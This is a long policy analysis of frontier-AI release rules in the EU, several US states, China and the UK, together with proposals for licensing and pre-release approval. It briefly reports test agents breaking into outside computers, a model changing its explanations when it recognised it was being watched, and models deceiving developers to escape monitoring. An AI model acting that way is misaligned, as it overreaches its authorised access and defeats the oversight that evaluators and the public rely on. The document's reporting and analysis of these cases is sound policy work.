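*Article 53*, a European Commission page with the current legal text, lists four duties for all developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documents covering training and test results, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before launch.

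Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. Developers must test these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission wants developers to address, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The EU's list is much broader than Executive Order 14409, which covers only cyber abilities.

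The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets its duties. Most of the relevant companies have signed, but Meta refused in July 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

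Under the Code, a developer runs a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk, using model tests and outside information such as records of past incidents.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable by criteria it has set in advance.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

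The developer must also have a safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework has to define risk levels and estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. It also has to describe any process by which governments influence the decision to go ahead. A developer that let US officials approve its customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, would therefore have to explain that arrangement to the EU.

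Before launch, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report on the risks it found and what it did about them, according to the law firm BCLP. The office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The public sees the training-data summary, but the technical documents for regulators are confidential.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing. Its commitments go further than most companies' own frameworks did in 2025, particularly in what a regulator gets to see. But the developer still writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them. If the AI Office disagrees, it has to use its own powers to act.

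### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. It can demand information, test models, order safeguards and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

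Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's evaluators can ask for a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what they did, which would stop the company from learning the tests and training its model to pass them. The Commission can insist on this access, whereas METR has employee-level access at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it in.

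The Commission may appoint outside experts to test a model. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the model's developer, or with any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the people who know the models best. For example, METR's arrangement with Anthropic might count against METR if the Commission wanted someone to test Claude.

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that refuses risks a fine. The AI Office can first hold talks with the developer, and if the developer offers safeguards, the Commission can make them binding.

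The July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a provisional finding that the developer has broken the Act. This power is the EU's closest equivalent to the order against Fable 5, and it could apply to a model that has not yet launched.

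A developer facing the Commission has better protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must identify an apparent breach of a published law, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The need to find a breach may not limit the Commission much, because leaving a serious systemic risk in place is itself a breach of Article 55. Open weights limit it more, because the Commission cannot recall them either.

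### How the Commission has used its powers

By late November 2026, the Commission had asked companies for information but had not announced a fine or ordered a model off the market. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.

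One set of requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after launch. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The second set was an easy place to begin because it concerned paperwork that any developer could have finished a year earlier.

The harder cases concern the agents that broke into other organisations' computers over the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which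 models were involved.

Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code's deadlines are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The deadlines cannot help in those cases because they start only when a company becomes aware of an incident.

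News reports in October described the Commission's requests as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step. The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* presents formal powers as a fallback if those are not enough. This approach makes sense for a new regulator that needs companies to explain their systems, but it is less suited to a launch that is two weeks away.

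Campaigners want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to back every stage of enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

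That capacity is still small. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety before the new powers took effect. The Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it will depend heavily on the companies' own tests and on whichever experts it can hire.

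### Does the law cover internal deployment?

The summer's incidents took place during testing, but the AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that, because of this exclusion, the Act doesn't cover the tests.

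But the EU AI Act may cover internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would include it and tests them against the objections. Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's "development" as well as its sale (text in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The Code also asks companies to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before launch.

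The exclusion most plausibly covers a prototype that nobody outside the company has used. It less plausibly covers a model that the company already sells in Europe and is testing again, because it applies only to research done before the model reaches the market. Using an unreleased model every day to write a company's software is also hard to describe as research. Only a court can settle what the exclusion covers, and a company that wanted to resist the AI Office's questions could take the matter to court.

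California's SB 53 explicitly covers a developer's internal use of its own models. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from that use. It must also send a summary of its assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public does not see the summaries, but they give the office some information about models that may never go on sale.

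### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the company's assessment of catastrophic risk and explains how much outside evaluators were involved. The company can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Most of this work is familiar to companies that already publish system cards, but they can now be penalised for leaving something out or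 making a false statement.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. No California official can use SB 53 to stop a launch. The law probably works mainly by giving lawyers and board members a reason to check that the company keeps the commitments in its framework. Anthropic can still rewrite its policy five times in a year, as long as it publicly explains each significant change within 30 days.

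SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Under the law's narrow definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, though a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt. An agent that breaks into another company's computers might therefore fall outside California's rule, even though the EU would expect a report within days.

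Two later California measures address a weakness in SB 53, which requires developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators but sets no standard for their independence. SB 813, a 2026 law, began as a proposal for the state to recognise independent bodies that verify AI models. AB 1405, from the same year, began as a plan to make AI auditors register with the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and the final law has no such ban.

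This removed the only provision in these state laws that directly addressed the release decision. Under the ban, the developer would still have judged the risk first, without needing a licence, and the attorney general could have gone to court only if she disagreed. But a company that released a model against its own evaluators' advice would have had a difficult case to defend. Under the final law, that release is lawful if the company publishes accurate documents and follows its framework.

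New York did keep some stricter rules. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million each. The state is also setting up a permanent office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and the attorney general can sue them.

Illinois goes further on verification. From 2028, its SB 315 requires someone other than the developer to audit whether the company's practices match its paperwork. Models released in 2026 and 2027 will be long out of date by then.

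Congress could override all of these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such rules in court. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so developers must obey the state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. Because the Democrats won in November, Congress is less likely to pass a bill that removes state rules without imposing federal duties in their place.

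### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company cannot lawfully open its service until the authorities have accepted the file, so the process is more than notification, though it is usually called "filing" in English.

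The company first tests its service against a technical standard. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The company sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can run its own tests before passing the file to the national office. An app that uses a model already on the register goes through a simpler local procedure.

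The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier. The system can therefore handle a steady flow of launches, but these figures do not measure how many companies gave up or changed their models during the process.

The standard's questions deal mainly with political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A model could pass them and still be very good at finding software flaws. China has the strongest control over when models are released to the public, but its tests target different dangers from the ones that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos.

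The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public there. They do not cover internal deployment. They probably do not cover open-weight releases either, because a company that publishes files for others to download is not necessarily providing a service. A Chinese developer could therefore need permission to launch a chatbot in Shanghai but not to publish the same model's weights worldwide.

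### The United Kingdom

The British government tests frontier models but has no statutory power to make companies submit them. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, evaluates models by agreement with the companies, as it did with Fable 5. The institute is much better funded than its US counterpart, and developers have reason to want its expertise.

The arrangement has given the UK earlier access to some models than many countries with stricter laws have had. But it depends on companies' goodwill. A company can refuse access, offer it too late to matter or launch despite a bad result, and the institute cannot stop it. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by autumn 2026.

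General law still applies after a release. A British company that mishandles personal data or sells a faulty product is liable whether or not AI was involved. The same is true elsewhere. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that applies strict product liability to software, including AI. An injured person will then not have to prove that the developer was careless. Liability can make a company cautious before launch, but it is a poor remedy for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

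### One launch under several sets of rules

Suppose a US developer with $2 billion in revenue plans a general release on 1 March 2027. It has signed the EU Code, its model will use more than 10²⁶ operations, and it realises on 1 December 2026 that training will pass the EU's threshold. Its calendar would look roughly like this:

- **By 15 December 2026:** It notifies the European Commission, which the AI Act requires within two weeks.
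- **By 12 January 2027:** It confirms its safety framework. The Code allows four weeks from the notification, and the framework must in any case be ready two weeks before launch. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
- **Before 1 March:** It appoints an EU representative, finishes the full risk assessment, sends its Model Report to the AI Office and publishes the training-data summary.
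- **By 1 March:** It publishes a transparency report that meets the Californian and New York rules. Its framework must already be online, and it must have registered with New York's new office.
- **Every three months:** It sends California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

An American company has nothing to file in the UK before releasing a model, though it may invite the AI Security Institute to test it. In China, the company could not open a public service until the regulator accepted its filing. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so in practice a "worldwide" launch by an American company leaves out China. If the company accepts the voluntary US review, federal officials could get the model up to 30 days before its first outside partners do.

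Only the Chinese step requires the company to wait for an answer. Launching in the United States before Europe would give the company more time for the EU risk assessment and Model Report. The December notification and the January deadline for the framework would stay the same, because they depend on when the company realises that training will pass the threshold. A restricted release to a few European companies would probably count as reaching the EU market, even if it were free.

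| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Similar to California | Public generative AI services that can influence opinion | No frontier AI law |
| Before release | Notify, test, reduce risks and send a Model Report | Publish a framework and a transparency report | Register and publish similar documents | Pass a security assessment and file | Nothing; testing is voluntary |
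| Who sees the results | AI Office; the public sees a training-data summary | The public, with redactions; a state office for internal use | The public, with redactions; a state office | The internet regulator | The AI Security Institute, if invited |
| Power to block or withdraw | Yes, the Commission | No | No | Yes, the regulator | No specific power |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | None specific to frontier models |
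| Kind of control | Notification, with power to intervene | Disclosure, with fines afterwards | Disclosure, with fines afterwards | Permission | Voluntary testing and general liability |

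## Should a public authority have to approve a release?

Outside China, a developer can usually release a frontier model without an official's approval. Several proposals made in 2025 and 2026 would change this. Prior approval makes a release unlawful until an authority permits it, while a blocking power lets the developer go ahead unless the authority objects. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the release would then go ahead under a blocking power but not under prior approval.

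### Hinton's drug-style authority

In a Guardian interview published on 3 November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for an independent authority like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve AI models before release. Companies would have to give it "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

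Hinton argued that thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, showed the danger of releasing a product first and suing its maker later. The history supports him, since Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the American market because the safety data did not satisfy her. But the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials, and some children were born with defects. So a restricted release can do harm while the authority is still considering a general release.

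Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company. Hinton said in an October podcast that meeting that burden takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and called this "the very least we should have for AI" (Financial Express, *‘Same as pharma’*). Few AI developers besides the largest could afford to spend that much.

The evidence for approval would be harder to produce for an AI model than for a drug. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose, and trials compare patients who took it with patients who did not. A general-purpose model has no single use to test. As Libnanews points out, it can also receive new tools after release, so a favourable result covers only the uses and conditions the testers examined.

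Statistical testing also works poorly for rare disasters. If a model makes no dangerous error in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean trials, all resembling real use. That is feasible for errors in medical answers, because testers can generate and mark answers in bulk. It is much less feasible when the risk comes from a persistent attacker who keeps changing methods, or from an agent that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity.

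### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and said the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the same time, Anthropic published a detailed framework modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

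The June framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei extended the government's role to what happens before a release. He set out five principles for a federal law:

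1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private testers they license, examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. They also try to steal the company's weights and secrets. The government can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
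3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them. They can work for the government or for a licensed private organisation.
4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company cannot use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. An agency can lengthen the wait, and safety work gets narrow exceptions.
5. **Pacing.** An agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It blocks models that pass a threshold without those safeguards.

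The second and fifth principles both let officials stop a model, but for different reasons. Under the second, officials must find an unacceptable risk in the model they are testing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary, summarises the fifth as keeping a model blocked if it lacks the required safeguards, even if it presents no imminent danger. Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he suggests CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could set them, but proposes no values himself.

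A company could release a new model to the public immediately, but would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one. The law would also need to stop rival developers from buying access to the model and using it in their own research, or the wait would apply only to the company that made it.

The wait also would not slow the industry much at its present speed. If training took no time, a 60-day wait would still allow six generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei has the narrower aim of preventing AI systems from producing their own successors faster than people can study them. A minimum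 wait would do that if the cycle shrank from months to days.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a shorter statement, which News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) attributes to Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes "evolving limits" on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing.

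OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November. On the logarithmic scale he used, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and it expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

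Pachocki listed several weaknesses himself. Developers calculate perplexity on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within a limit and still build a much more powerful model.

OpenAI's 2026 statement does not say who would set the limits, check the measurements or punish a company that ignored them. The company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific, calling for an international authority able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The 2026 statement leaves "society" to decide how far AI should surpass people, but gives no procedure for deciding. It does include a concrete reason for common rules. OpenAI paused training in September at a cost to its business, without knowing whether other laboratories were applying similar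 standards.

### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before they are deployed. Developers would have to take part and hand over the information the department requested, and any that deployed a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could still deploy a model that got a bad result. The department would use what it learned to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight.

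Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

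| Proposal | Who would decide | What the proposal could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's authority | An independent regulator | Release, until the company shows that benefits exceed harms |
| Amodei's principles | A government agency, helped by licensed testers | Training, internal use or release; early use of a model to build its successors |
| OpenAI's statement | Unspecified | Progress past a threshold without safeguards |
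| Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy tests; the developer still decides | Deployment by a company that refuses to take part |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced development until rules exist |

### When does a delay pay?

A simple model shows what supporters and opponents of these plans disagree about. Suppose testing takes *d* months, and the new system would bring benefits worth *B* a month more than existing systems do. The system has probability *p* of causing a serious harm with cost *H*, and testing catches and prevents that harm with probability *q*.

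If the developer releases the system now, the public gains *dB* during the months that testing would have taken and faces an expected harm of *pH*. If the developer waits, the public loses *dB*, but the expected harm falls to *p*(1 − *q*)*H*. The delay therefore prevents an expected harm of *pqH*, and it pays when

*pqH* > *dB*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two people disagree about how dangerous an AI system is. They agree that testing it takes three months, that the system is worth $2 billion a month, and that the tests have an even chance of preventing the harm.

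| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting, *dB* | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Chance of serious harm, *p* | 0.1% | 5% |
| Cost of the harm, *H* | $20 billion | $500 billion |
| Chance that testing prevents it, *q* | 50% | 50% |
| Expected harm prevented, *pqH* | $10 million | $12.5 billion |
| Longest delay worth accepting | Under 4 hours | About 6 months |

Better testing would not make the two people agree. Even if the tests were perfect and took only a week, the sceptic would still be giving up about $460 million in benefits to prevent $20 million in expected harm. The two differ by a factor of 50 on *p* and 25 on *H*, so their estimates of the expected harm differ by a factor of 1,250, which is larger than any plausible change to the length or quality of testing.

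Hardly any data exist to settle *p* or *H*. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades at 10–20%, but he calls this a personal estimate, and it covers every future system, so it can't be used as *p* for one model. To explain why he gives such numbers, he said that people would not board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes the interview). The comparison works if the risk really is that high, but someone who puts it at one in a million would board the bus.

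Estimates of *H* vary as widely. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned in September that misaligned agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within 6 to 12 months. Hinton worries about permanently losing control of AI. If *H* includes extinction, even a tiny *p* can justify almost any delay, so the model is not much help in choosing between a delay of three months and one of thirty years.

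The formula also leaves out any use of the extra time other than testing. Amodei wrote that spending another year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, *q* includes the chance that researchers find a way to make the system safer, and a long delay might prevent harms that no test would have caught.

### Driverless cars in San Francisco

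California already requires companies to get permits from two state agencies before they release one kind of autonomous system, the driverless taxi. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Companies first test with a safety driver, then without one, and then move to a commercial service.

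By the summer of 2023, Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, were running driverless cars in San Francisco with restrictions. Both companies applied for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials objected. The fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which the cars got in the way of its crews, for example by stopping in front of fire engines.

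On 10 August, the commissioners listened to more than six hours of public comment before voting. Some blind and disabled residents said the cars gave them independence and did not refuse them rides, unlike some human drivers. Taxi drivers feared for their work, and other residents complained about blocked streets. The commission approved both applications by three votes to one. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had worked as a lawyer for Cruise. He acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed the cars could make roads safer.

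A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet. Then, on 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were not safe for the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not told officials what it showed.

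Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. These sums were trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, while Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

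The approval process was least useful for predicting the failure. Nobody at the August hearing could have been expected to foresee a second collision followed by a badly chosen attempt to pull over. Road tests could not have ruled out such rare events either. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than human drivers'. Cruise had announced its first million driverless miles only in February 2023.

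The permits were more useful after the crash, because the DMV could stop the service without first suing Cruise or proving a crime. It stopped the service 22 days after the crash, and would probably have acted sooner if Cruise had explained the dragging clearly on the first day.

California still requires both sets of permits in 2026, and the state has filled some gaps in its rules. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before then, they had no driver to ticket. Companies must also direct their cars away from an emergency within two minutes of a request from the emergency services.

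### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK created its approval system for driverless vehicles before driverless services became common there. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching the road. The safety standard must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

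A named company remains responsible for how each authorised car drives. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with heavier penalties if someone later dies or is seriously injured. These offences address the problem that had delayed California's response to the Cruise crash.

The full system is not yet running. In 2025 the government brought forward small pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026, and planned to put the rest of the Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Parliament set the main rules in 2024, but officials still had to write the detailed safety principles and procedures. A similar law for frontier models would probably also take several years to put into effect, and developers would release many new models in that time.

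### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Officials could copy the staged permits. A developer might need one permission to give an agent internet access during tests, another to admit selected customers and a third for general release. Each stage would produce evidence for the next. Fast suspension and a legal duty of candour would also work for models that the developer hosts. Both depend less on prediction than a single decision before launch does.

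The safety standard is much harder to copy. A self-driving car does one job, so regulators can compare it with human drivers. Crashes are visible, happen in a known place and leave physical evidence, whereas a chatbot can give dangerous advice to someone who never reports it. People can also use the same model for tasks as different as writing a school essay and planning an attack, and there is no careful and competent human to compare it with across all those uses.

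The possible scale of harm differs too. San Francisco could learn from a few hundred cars because each could hurt only the people near it, whereas a flaw in a popular model reaches millions of users at once. A small first stage may also not show what happens when many copies of an agent work together.

### Who would control the regulator?

The most common objection to licensing is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many safety concerns are sincere but warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Large developers can afford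 lawyers and test teams, so complicated rules may hurt their smaller competitors more.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture a regulator over many years and mostly out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and the public distrusts the industry (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises both positions). Amodei would also apply the rules only to frontier companies. Hot Air objects that Anthropic's sample legislation sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's largest models use. The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June framework would protect most small developers, but a bill with only the computing threshold would not.

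Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of capture than Amodei's essay. According to Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, a draft bill that the company promoted in October would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. In November, Amodei asked for nearly the opposite. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, he says that states should remain free to pass stronger rules and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. One of Anthropic's lobbyists had already promised to revise the draft. As an easy test, Bullock proposes writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to support it publicly.

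Politicians, like companies, can misuse a regulator. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but wrote nothing about aligning the officials who could block it.

The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 showed that officials can already stop a release with little explanation, so the risk of political misuse is a weaker argument against a new law. A statute could add the published criteria and the appeal process that the suspension lacked, though it would not remove political pressure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic calls for a power to block dangerous models and, in the same passage, warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed" authority.

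A regulator also needs people who understand the models. The US testing centre is too small for this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis of an OpenAI proposal from June, concluded that most of what such a system needs "has yet to be built". Governments could fill part of the gap by licensing private testers and charging developers for the work. American drug companies have paid fees towards FDA reviews since 1992. The fees paid for more reviewers and faster decisions, but also made the agency partly dependent on the industry's money.

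More staff would not solve the scientific problem. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could give companies official backing without changing what they do. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra support their concern. Tom's Hardware reports that the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and changed its explanations to suit the study. If tests reveal little, *q* is low and delaying a release to run them achieves little.

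The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Hinton's authority would have to reject every sufficiently powerful model if companies must prove safety and nobody knows how, but approve nearly all of them if officials must prove danger. Amodei's fifth principle avoids some of this difficulty, because an inspector can check whether a company has installed a required safeguard even if the inspector can't calculate the remaining risk. Someone still has to choose safeguards that work.

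### Lost benefits and rival models

Delay also harms people, because a model that could help doctors or repair software can do neither while it waits for approval. The people who would have benefited rarely know it, so regulators tend to get more blame for approving a harmful product than for holding up a useful one. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risks. He recommended that companies adopt rough safeguards early and revise them often, much as they develop their products.

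That approach suits harms that people can notice and correct, but it does little to address Hinton's concern about harms that happen once. An approval system could handle both kinds of harm by quickly approving models that add little to existing capabilities and reserving long reviews for those that cross a new threshold. A fixed deadline would further limit delays if the authority had enough staff to finish reviews in time.

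Foreign and open-weight models limit what any national approval system can achieve. In September 2026, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. If an American authority delays a model's release for six months, attackers may have downloaded a comparable one before the review ends.

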